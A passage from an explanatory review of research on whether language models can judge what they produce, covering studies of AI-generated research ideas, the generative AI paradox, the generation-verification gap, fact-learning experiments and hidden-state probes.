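Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores on each, but none of the final differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones.

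Before the experiments, reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. One wrote that an AI-generated idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, and that otherwise there might be no paper. Reviewers who saw the results could tell when a method barely beat a simpler one or cost too much to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that earlier reviewers had overlooked.

Some AI ideas appealed to reviewers partly because they included plans that were impractical to carry out. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer marked it down for lacking human evaluation. Six AI ideas and no human ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way. When Si and colleagues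 excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further after execution than the human ideas' scores.

Luck in the choice of ideas may explain a little of the drop. Before execution, the 24 AI ideas scored on average about half a point higher overall than all 49 AI ideas in the first study. Because the ratings are so unreliable, some of that advantage would probably disappear on a second review. Even if all of it did, that would explain only about a quarter of the two-point drop.

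The results do not show that the AI ideas were worthless. Several researchers developed their projects into paper submissions. One AI idea, for shortening and focusing a model's long answers, averaged 5.0 overall after execution, well above the human average. But the early ratings poorly predicted which ideas would succeed. Scores before and after execution correlated only weakly in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas.

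Both studies used a model that is now well behind the best current models, and both covered one narrow kind of research. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys work up to June 2026 and still concludes that generated ideas often get worse when someone implements them. It cites only one study for this, in its introduction, so the survey is not a replication. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) repeats the basic design on a smaller scale, with an automated research system in place of the human researchers. Ten people rated the ideas, the system turned each idea into a short empirical study, and a language model compared the results. Automation makes testing the ideas much cheaper, but a bad result may reflect the system's research skills rather than the idea.

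### Rediscovering what people found later

An easier check is to test whether a model can come up with ideas that researchers published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. If it succeeds, it has produced an idea that it could not have looked up and that experts thought worth publishing.

Leakage and hindsight can both inflate the success rate. A paper that appeared after the cutoff may have circulated earlier as a draft, a talk or code, and the model may have trained on that. Whoever writes the prompt already knows the answer, and a prompt that names the two fields a later paper combined gives away much of the idea. A judge who knows the published concept may also see a match in a vague answer. One safeguard would be to write the prompts only from documents that predate the cutoff. Another would be to mix in plausible concepts that nobody has published and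 count how often judges think the model has "reconstructed" those.

The result also depends on how close a match has to be and whether every attempt counts or only the best one. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) used a checklist to compare ideas from automated research systems with published papers. The ideas fully matched 24% of the items about the research problem, but only 5% of those in each of the other categories, such as the method. The average score roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29, when only the best idea for each paper counted.

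Testing for rediscovery can also underrate a model, because a good idea that no person has had yet would count as a failure.

### How many ideas someone has to read

The value of a model's untested ideas also depends on how many bad ones someone has to go through to find a good one. Suppose 5% of a model's research ideas are good. Someone would then have to go through an average of 19 bad ideas for every good one.

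At that rate, a reader has to go through an average of 1/0.05, or 20, ideas to find a good one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need to read 59. If each idea took about 32 minutes to review, as the proposals did in the first study by Si and colleagues, finding a good one would take an expert around 11 hours on average.

That assumes the reader can recognise a good idea on sight, which the execution study gives reason to doubt. If someone had to carry out each idea to judge it, at 103 hours apiece, finding one good idea would take about 2,060 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The 5% might also be ideas that look good only until someone tests them. If a quarter of these succeeded, as in GPT-4's first round of drug pairs, the reader would need about 80 candidates for each success.

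Whether untested inventions are worth generating depends on the cost of a test. If 5% of candidates succeed, a find has to be worth more than 20 times the cost of checking one candidate. A laboratory that can test drug pairs cheaply may accept those odds, but a student who asks for a reference and gets an invented one will not.

A filter that rejects bad candidates before anyone reads them would change the calculation. The table shows how three imaginary filters would sort 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are good.

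| Filter | Good ones kept | Bad ones passed | Left to read | Good ones among them | Read per good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Weak | 56% | 44% | 446 | 28 | 16 |
| Fair | 80% | 20% | 230 | 40 | 6 |
| Strict on bad ideas | 80% | 5% | 88 | 40 | 2 |

The weak filter is right about as often as the reviewers in the first study by Si and colleagues agreed with one another. It saves the reader very little work per good idea and throws away nearly half of them. The fair filter cuts the reading per good idea by more than two thirds. Because bad candidates outnumber good ones by 19 to 1 in this example, a filter's usefulness depends mainly on how many bad ideas it lets through. Galitsky (2026), in *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, reports that adding logical constraints and a search for the best explanation increased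 the yield of feasible inventions. Other systems use a trained critic or an outside check.

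## Tests of whether a model can judge what it can produce

The easiest way to filter a model's ideas is to have the same model judge them. This is useful only if its judgments contain some information that it did not use in its first attempt, and researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether they do.

### Why checking might be easier, and why it might not

People often recognise a name they could not recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, see reasons to expect the same of language models. To check whether Paris is the capital of France, a model only has to choose between "yes" and "no". To name the capital, it has to choose from its whole vocabulary, and a longer answer gives it several chances to go wrong. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues also implies that generating valid text is at least as hard, in one sense, as recognising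 it.

On the other hand, a model that has never come across a fact can't check claims against it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) add in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model that understood its flaws might have avoided them. Training may also favour production over judgement, because it rewards a model for reproducing text and teaches it to judge text only where that helps it do so.

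The answer may depend on what the model is judging. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgment. Factual judgment is about whether a statement is true, and researchers can mark it against known answers and trace it to particular training texts. Computational judgment is about whether a solution works. A completed sudoku grid is quick to check but can take a long time to find. Most computer scientists believe that for some problems this is true of every possible method, though nobody has proved it. Aesthetic judgment is about whether something is good. A reader can recognise Shakespeare's brilliance without being able to write like him, but there is no answer key for marking such judgments. Most of the tests below cover factual and computational judgment, which are easier to mark than judgments of stories.

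### Producing, detecting and explaining flaws

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI separately measured how well models could write an answer, detect that an answer has a flaw, and describe the flaw. They trained the models on human examples of all three, mainly for the task of summarizing one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game.

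To compare the abilities on one scale, the researchers had a model write two answers, then chose between them in a different way for each ability. For production, they chose at random, as a baseline. For detection, they chose the answer that the model rated as less likely to be flawed. For explanation, the model criticised both answers, people judged whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was, and the researchers chose the answer with the milder criticism. A perfect judge would win 75% of comparisons with a random pick from the same pair, because half the time both would pick the same answer, and a draw counts as half a win.

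Both methods of choosing beat the baseline except on tasks the models could not do at all, so the models could detect some of their own flaws. On summaries, detection worked better than explanation, and the gap remained in larger models. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge that they do not express in their critiques. Detection also worked better on a logic puzzle, but explanation worked better on addition and reading comprehension.

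The design may have made it easier for a model both to detect flaws and to critique them. A model could detect likely flaws from a writing style that often went with them, without identifying any particular mistake. When writing critiques, it could guess at flaws with little penalty, because people threw out invalid criticisms. The critiques still helped human reviewers find flaws that someone had deliberately hidden in a summary. Reviewers found 45% of these flaws with the model's critiques and 27% without.

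### The generative AI paradox

A year later, West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models acquire the ability to generate more readily than the ability to understand. They state the hypothesis for a task t as

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where g is performance at generating, u is performance at understanding and ε is a reasonably large margin. The hypothesis is therefore about people and models of equal generating skill. It would hold for a model that judges better than it writes, provided that a person who writes equally well judges better still.

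In the first test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did tasks such as continuing a dialogue or summarising a document, and then chose the correct response to similar tasks from a list. At least one of the models was better than people at generating responses but worse than people at choosing them on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models were on seven.

GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the wrong options it was given. On XSUM, a summarisation dataset, it chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. To make the subtly wrong summaries, the researchers replaced up to two names or other details in the source and had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. Because GPT-4 wrote these wrong options and people wrote the right ones, a bias towards its own style may have lowered its score.

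In the second test, models answered questions about text they had just written, and often made mistakes. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends building a house and then answered that Bob, the architect, had sketched it once. West and colleagues count this as an error because the story mentions years of "sketching designs". But the story attributes those years to all three friends, so the answer is at least arguable. The researchers chose this and a few other examples because GPT-4 had got the questions wrong. The main test used multiple-choice questions, such as picking the best summary of an article that the model had written.

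The human side of the comparison is weaker than the formula suggests, because nobody measured how well the same person wrote and judged. One group of people wrote the reference answers and another chose between the options. The choosers were crowdworkers who had passed a qualification round, and their score came from a majority vote of three. In the second test, the researchers assumed that people could answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

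West and colleagues suggest several causes, including the training objective and the amount of text models are trained on. A model can reuse a solution from that text where a person would have to reason. They also report an exception in which GPT-4 was often better at checking its sentences than at writing them correctly. This happened when the sentences had to meet precise constraints, such as having ten words with "soft" third, "beach" seventh and "math" last.

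### Misjudging questions that a model can answer

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that can answer a question can also mark other models' answers to it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 marked one another's answers to 905 trivia questions, along with those of a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, without seeing the correct answers. People independently marked all the answers too.

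The last column of this table shows the average score a judge would get by calling every answer correct, calculated from the models' accuracy. These averages are approximate because the researchers excluded some uncertain verdicts.

| Judge | Own answers right | Verdicts right | Always saying "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 71% |

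PaLM-2's verdicts were no more accurate than approving every answer would have been. It looks like an exception because it judged more accurately than it answered, but that was mainly because most of the answers it marked were right. Only GPT-4 clearly did better than approving every answer.

More surprisingly, the judges often made mistakes on questions they had answered correctly themselves. Oh and colleagues expected near-perfect marking on these questions and report 80–90% accuracy, but their counts give 77–79%. By those counts, PaLM-2 accepted 84% of the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 accepted 68% and GPT-4 accepted 20%. GPT-4 erred more often in the other direction, rejecting 21% of the right answers. It also marked about 7.7% of its own correct answers as something other than correct.

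The researchers also find it paradoxical that judges accepted right answers to questions they had got wrong. GPT-4 did so in 35 of 45 cases. But this is what one would expect if recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, so it does not have to be a fault. (PaLM-2 did so in 296 of 332 cases, but it accepted nearly everything.)

Later work showed that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on which model's answers it is judging. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another on 12 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models' mistakes are harder to notice because these models tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, while weak models often contradict themselves.

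Zhou and colleagues also found that judges rejected correct solutions more often when the problems were hard. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they could reject a correct solution because their own was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections contained this kind of error.

### The generation-verification gap

Accuracy at judging and accuracy at answering are hard to compare directly, since a judge can get half its verdicts right by guessing and a trivia contestant cannot. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, avoid this problem by measuring how much a model's verdicts improve its answers. They define the generation-verification gap as

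gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

where f is the model that answers, g is the model that judges and J is the average score, such as accuracy. The term û_g is the judge's rating of an answer, and w turns the rating into a weight. In the simplest version, accepted answers have a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0, so the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all of them. To test self-judgment, the same model fills both roles.

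Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right six times, an accuracy of 60%. It then judges its answers, accepting five of the six right ones and one of the four wrong ones. Five of the six accepted answers are right, or 83.3%, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy is 23.3 percentage points. The model also rejected a right answer, which matters if that was the unusual one.

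More generally, if a model's accuracy is a and it accepts a share r of right answers and a share q of wrong ones, the accuracy after filtering is

ar / (ar + (1 − a)q)

The table uses this formula with r fixed at 5/6. The last column shows the relative gap, which is the gap divided by its maximum possible value, 100% minus the original accuracy.

| Accuracy before | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
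|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 27.0% | 17.0 | 19% |
| 60% | 25% | 83.3% | 23.3 | 58% |
| 90% | 25% | 96.8% | 6.8 | 68% |
| 99% | 25% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 70% |
| 99% | 75% | 99.1% | 0.1 | 10% |

The judge is equally good in the first four rows, but the gap falls to less than a point once the model is nearly always right, because few errors remain to be corrected. A small gap therefore does not prove poor judgment. The last row adds a second effect: a strong model's few remaining errors are likely to be subtle, and the judge may accept most of them. Zhou and colleagues observed the combined result when GPT-4o filtered other models' mathematical answers. The improvement was largest for weak-to-medium models and small for the strongest.

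### How the gap varies with task and size

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models that had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The models answered each question 128 times and judged each answer once. These are the results for four sizes of Qwen2, in percentages for accuracy and the relative gap and in percentage points for the gap:

| Parameters | Maths: accuracy | Maths: gap | Maths: relative gap | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
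|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

On school mathematics problems, the models rated their own answers from 1 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 8. The relative gap grew with model size, while the absolute gap levelled off as accuracy improved. Song and colleagues conclude that, with a suitable method of judging, the relative gap grows steadily with pretraining compute. The growth is less steady in some of their data. In the older Qwen1.5 family, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion-parameter one. The trend also disappeared in two of the three families of instruction-trained models they tested.

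A Sudoku solution is, in theory, easier to check than to produce, but only the largest models improved when they filtered their own answers. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller models apparently could not reason well enough even to check a grid.

On trivia, models of all sizes showed almost no gap between producing answers and judging them. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either has the relevant fact or lacks it, so checking adds nothing. Davidson and colleagues did find a gap for facts, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could tell right answers from wrong ones about some sports results and share prices that they could not reliably supply. This fits training experiments in which models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it.

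The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Davidson and colleagues showed the models a right answer and a wrong one. Song and colleagues had the models choose only among their own answers, so the ability to recognise the right answer did not help if a model never produced it. The wrong answers were also the models' own, which probably made them harder for the models to reject.

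#### Newer models and other judges

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 37 models and nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They measured the accept-or-reject version of the gap, which is accuracy among accepted answers minus accuracy overall. Verification again helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depended on knowledge. Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family.

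Self-judgment barely helped the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which were trained to reason at length. One explanation is that these models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Another is that judges favour reasoning like their own. Lu and colleagues found that the more a judge's solutions resembled those of the model it was marking, the more wrong answers it accepted. A different judge should help if the two share blind spots, but a model that already corrects itself has less need for a second check.

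Imperfect self-judgment can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on the answers the models themselves had accepted, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. A single attempt became more likely to be right, but a large batch became less likely to include any right answer. The models may have been rejecting rare but correct answers. Variety also fell when a larger model judged the answers, but not when the researchers filtered with the true answers, so mistaken verdicts caused the loss rather than filtering itself.

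### How the paradox and the gap can both hold

The generative AI paradox compares a model with people, whereas the generation-verification gap compares a model's filtered answers with its unfiltered ones, so a model can have a large gap and still be a much worse judge than a person. Suppose a person and a model both answer 60% of questions correctly, and each then discards the answers they judge to be wrong. The model accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so filtering raises its accuracy to 80%, a gap of 20 points. The person accepts 95% of their right answers and 5% of their wrong ones, so filtering raises their accuracy to about 97%.

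The results of Oh and colleagues seem harder to reconcile with a positive gap, because they compare each model's judging with its own answering. GPT-4 judged answers correctly less often than it answered questions correctly. Its verdicts would still have made a useful filter, because on the questions it had solved, 74% of all the answers it graded were right, compared with 92% of those it accepted. PaLM-2's verdicts would not have been a useful filter, since they raised the share of right answers only from 84% to 85%.

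The relevant comparison depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether a model should screen its own drafts needs to know the gap between how well it judges and how well it produces. An editor or laboratory thinking of replacing human reviewers with a model needs to know how well it judges compared with people, which a positive gap does not measure.

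## Training experiments and internal analysis of producing and judging

Tests on finished models measure how well the models produce and judge, but can't show whether the two abilities develop together or use the same parts of the network. To find out, researchers have trained models on one ability and tested the other, and have examined networks' internal activity.

### Teaching models invented facts

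It is hard to tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues taught models 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. They trained a small model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

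The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models to produce the fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to check it ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). For the checking questions, they asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not do well by always saying yes. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria, to make sure that the models had not learned to link the drug with illness in general.

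The score for producing is the probability that the model gives the right answer. The score for checking is

(1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer)

where α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. A model that always gave the same verdict could score α or 1 − α, so the researchers subtract the larger of the two to see how much the checking is worth.

Suppose that partway through training, a model names Hoibalbali 10% of the time, accepts it 90% of the time and rejects a wrong drug 70% of the time. It scores 10% for producing. If half the proposed answers are wrong, it scores 80% for checking, which is 30 points better than always giving the same verdict. If only a tenth are wrong, it scores 88%, which is 2 points worse than accepting everything. Whether the model's checking is useful therefore depends on the share of proposed answers that are wrong. Davidson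 and colleagues assumed an even split in their experiments.

In all four families and at both sizes, models learned to check facts before they learned to produce them. For a while, a model could check a fact with accuracy well above chance but almost never produce it. This gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. The training loss, which developers usually watch to track progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

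The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, but the ability to check them declined slowly and levelled off, so a model can still recognise a fact that it no longer recalls. The ability to check levelled off at a higher point in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

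In the last phase, the researchers rewrote every sentence about a fact to give a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one, but when asked to check the answers, they accepted both. This reverses the usual gap, because a model that always accepts both answers scores 50% at telling them apart even if it produces the new one every time. The models probably accepted both because the training text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. Real news has the same shortcoming, since an article about a new prime minister seldom includes the fact that the previous one no longer holds the office.

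These results come from models that had already finished their main training and were tested on short, clear sentences that each stated one fact. The researchers did not test whether the better checking helped models improve their own answers.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether leading models show the same pattern, using real facts from 2002 to 2024 that get different amounts of coverage. People write a lot about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, less about NBA basketball scores, and very little about winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. For each fact, a model had to supply the value, accept the right value and reject a wrong one. The wrong values were close to the right ones. For example, a wrong index value was off by up to 2%.

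Models did better on both tasks when events had more coverage. For the oldest and least covered events, they could neither produce nor check the values. With somewhat more coverage they could check the values but not reliably produce them, and with the most coverage they could do both. Models reached this last stage earliest for share prices, and never fully reached it for lottery numbers from any year.

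The table shows percentages averaged over the three kinds of fact. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how much more often a model accepted right values than wrong ones. Guessing would score 0 and a perfect judge would score 100.

| Model | Produced the right value | Accepted the right value | Rejected a wrong value | Checking, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 46 |
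| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 34 |

Davidson and colleagues subtract the producing score from the uncorrected checking score and find a gap in every model, with the widest gaps in the smallest models. But guessing alone scores 50% on checking, which inflates the gap. GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap, 39 points, although it scored zero on producing and below chance on checking. Once the checking scores are corrected for guessing, the other five models score about the same on both tasks. A model that knew 45% of the values and guessed its verdicts on the rest would also score about 45 in the last column. These averages therefore do not show that the models recognised facts they could not recall.

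The evidence is better for particular periods. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, or 68 after the correction. The researchers imagine Alice and Bob disagreeing about such a game, with Alice in the right. If each asks GPT-5.4 to check their own version, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. (This treats the two verdicts as independent.)

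Letting the models reason for longer barely changed what they could produce. It made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to accept a value, whether right or wrong. Its acceptance of right values rose from 71% to 91%, while its rejection of wrong ones fell from 54% to 43%. Several models often declined to supply a value they were unlikely to know, but none ever declined to check one.

The researchers also looked for traces of outdated answers, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. This resembles how models accepted old answers in the invented-facts experiment, but here they may have been unsure of the date.

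Davidson and colleagues suggest that the study of Qwen2 models found no gap on trivia because it used facts the models had already learned thoroughly. That can't be the whole explanation, since the smallest model answered only 6.5% of the questions correctly.

### Sums that models compute but do not check

A model may also have the right answer and fail to use it. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Validation Gap*. They gave four small models simple problems such as "Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more," each with a worked solution, and asked whether the solution was valid.

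Some solutions had an error in one place, such as "5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 13 apples." Others repeated the error, as in "5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 16 apples." All four models could complete the sum correctly every time. The table shows how often they correctly judged both a solution with an error and its error-free version.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in the sum and the final answer |
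|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The mathematics model was the best at detecting an error that appeared once and the worst at detecting an error that was repeated. This suggests it was comparing the two numbers in the solution rather than checking the sum.

To find out how the models reached their verdicts, the researchers looked for circuits, which are sets of connections in a network that together produce a particular behaviour. They also carried out interventions, in which they changed part of the network's internal activity while it was running to test whether that part affected the output.

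Less than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' verdicts. The circuits included what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, components in the lower to middle layers that respond when the digits of the sum match those of the final answer. The researchers gave a model solutions with a repeated error and replaced the activity of a few consistency heads with activity recorded when the numbers did not match. The model then detected many more of the errors. Replacing the activity of randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

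The circuits for computing the sum were mostly in higher layers. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a probe could read the correct sum only from those layers. A check in the middle layers therefore cannot use the sum, because the model has not computed it yet.

In a second intervention, the researchers took activity from layer 22 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the correct sum was available, and added it to layer 1. Detection of repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, while detection of errors that appeared in only one place fell only slightly. Similar interventions greatly improved detection in Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 Mini but helped Llama less. The models were already computing the sums needed to catch the errors, but the results were not reaching the part of the network that did the checking.

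This explanation may not hold outside the test. The models had to give their verdict in the next word, so they could not first redo the sum in writing, which would have put the result in the text and made it available to the early layers. The test also covered only the addition of two single-digit numbers, and the method for finding circuits is approximate and can miss parts of them.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a memory task. The prompt assigned a word to a label, such as "apple" to KEY1, then asked for that word after a long stretch of filler and a competing assignment. In one test, when Qwen2.5 3B named the wrong word, a probe could recover the right one from its last layer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. In a version with longer filler, repeating the right assignment closer to the question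 raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. But this repair only works if someone knows which assignment is right, so a model could not use it to find its own mistakes.

### Training one ability and testing the other

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics in two ways. They rewarded one version of each model for solving problems correctly, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. In both cases a program with the known answers set the rewards, so the models relied on outside help to learn to judge.

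The researchers then tested how well the models judged another model's solutions and how well they solved problems from six benchmarks. The figures are the percentages of verdicts and answers that were correct.

| Parameters | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
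| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training the smallest model to solve problems barely improved its judgement, and the same training made the middle model's judgement worse. Training to judge improved judgement in all three models, and they then solved problems about as well as the models trained to solve. They also wrote shorter solutions, with the largest model averaging 1,152 tokens per problem, against 4,458 after training to solve.

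Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not bring a matching improvement in judging, but learning to judge does improve solving. The first finding is much less clear in the largest model, where training to solve raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 for training to judge. Three model sizes are too few to tell whether the difference would disappear in larger models.

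Training to solve did not always help much. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the smallest model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge, with each final answer chosen by a vote among several of the model's answers. For this model, training to judge therefore needed to add only two percentage points to match training to solve.

Judging a mathematical answer usually involves working out the problem, so a model trained to judge also practises solving. That practice could explain the benefit even if there is no general link between criticism and production. The researchers instead credit better error detection. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes more often than the one trained to solve, which did barely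 better than the untrained model.

Training the smallest model to judge also made its verdicts more useful for choosing among its own answers. Before training, adding the verdicts to the vote lowered the model's score on the Minerva benchmark from 14.3% to 10.7%. After training to solve, adding them lowered the score from 15.8% to 13.6%. After training to judge, adding them left the Minerva score unchanged and raised the MATH500 score from 55.2% to 56.4%.

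Alternating between training to solve and training to judge gave the two smaller models, in their mixed training, the highest average solving scores of the methods tested. The largest model scored 40.3% with alternation, against 38.9% when trained only to solve. Training a model to judge may therefore be worthwhile even for a developer who cares only about its answers.

Theory also explains why a model can get better at judging answers without getting better at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers judges that score an answer by how much training has raised its probability. It proves that such a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones even if training has raised the probability of the right answers by no more than a constant factor. For example, if training raises the probability of a right answer from one in a billion to ten in a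 billion and leaves the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged, the judge will score the right answer higher, but the model will still almost never write it.

### Signs of error inside the network

If a network encodes information about its own mistakes but doesn't use it, developers could improve self-critique by making that information available. Many studies use probes to look for this information in hidden states, the numbers that a network passes from layer to layer.

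Networks contain information that their answers leave out. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that simple models trained on language models' hidden states, with a few dozen examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one trained to reason at length. But getting a better estimate from the hidden states is different from detecting that the written answer is wrong.

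Some probes seem to predict mistakes. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained one to predict whether Qwen3 4B would write correct code, before the model had written any. The probe scored 0.88 (guessing scores 0.5), while a prediction from prompt length scored 0.66. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, so the probe may have been detecting hard problems rather than mistakes. Di Cicco also wanted to study how the network changes when the model repairs its code, but successful repairs were too rare.

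Hidden states add less information once a study accounts for what the model's output or the prompt already reveals. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence visible in a model's output removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal across 14 models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. The paper points out that a network has to represent its decision to answer or refuse, but need not represent whether an answer is true, because that depends on the world. Servedio et al. (2025) note that earlier studies of truthfulness in hidden states often used artificial datasets, so their results may not carry over to text that models write.

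Hidden states can carry information beyond difficulty, however. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across different questions once difficulty was taken into account, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, where difficulty is equal.

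A model trying to correct itself would benefit most from knowing where its reasoning went wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for that point in wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted the solutions from many intermediate points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. In some solutions, it almost never could after a single step.

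A probe distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with a score of 0.81 at both model sizes, but a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. In the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the wrong solutions with a single fatal step, after which the model could not recover, as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued at every point tested.

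Finding the fatal step was harder still. These steps typically come about 70% to 75% of the way through a solution, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. No single probe beat the rule, but averaging five probes did in one of two versions of the training, which suggests that the hidden states contain at least a little information about where the error is. The researchers may have missed some of this information because their labels for the fatal steps were noisy and they sometimes read hidden states from the wrong position.

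Even a successful probe would not show that a model can criticise itself. A probe reads the network's activity, but it learns from examples that someone has already marked as right or wrong, so its judgements are not the model's own. The model may not use the same information when it judges its answers, as the arithmetic experiments show.

### How separate the two abilities are

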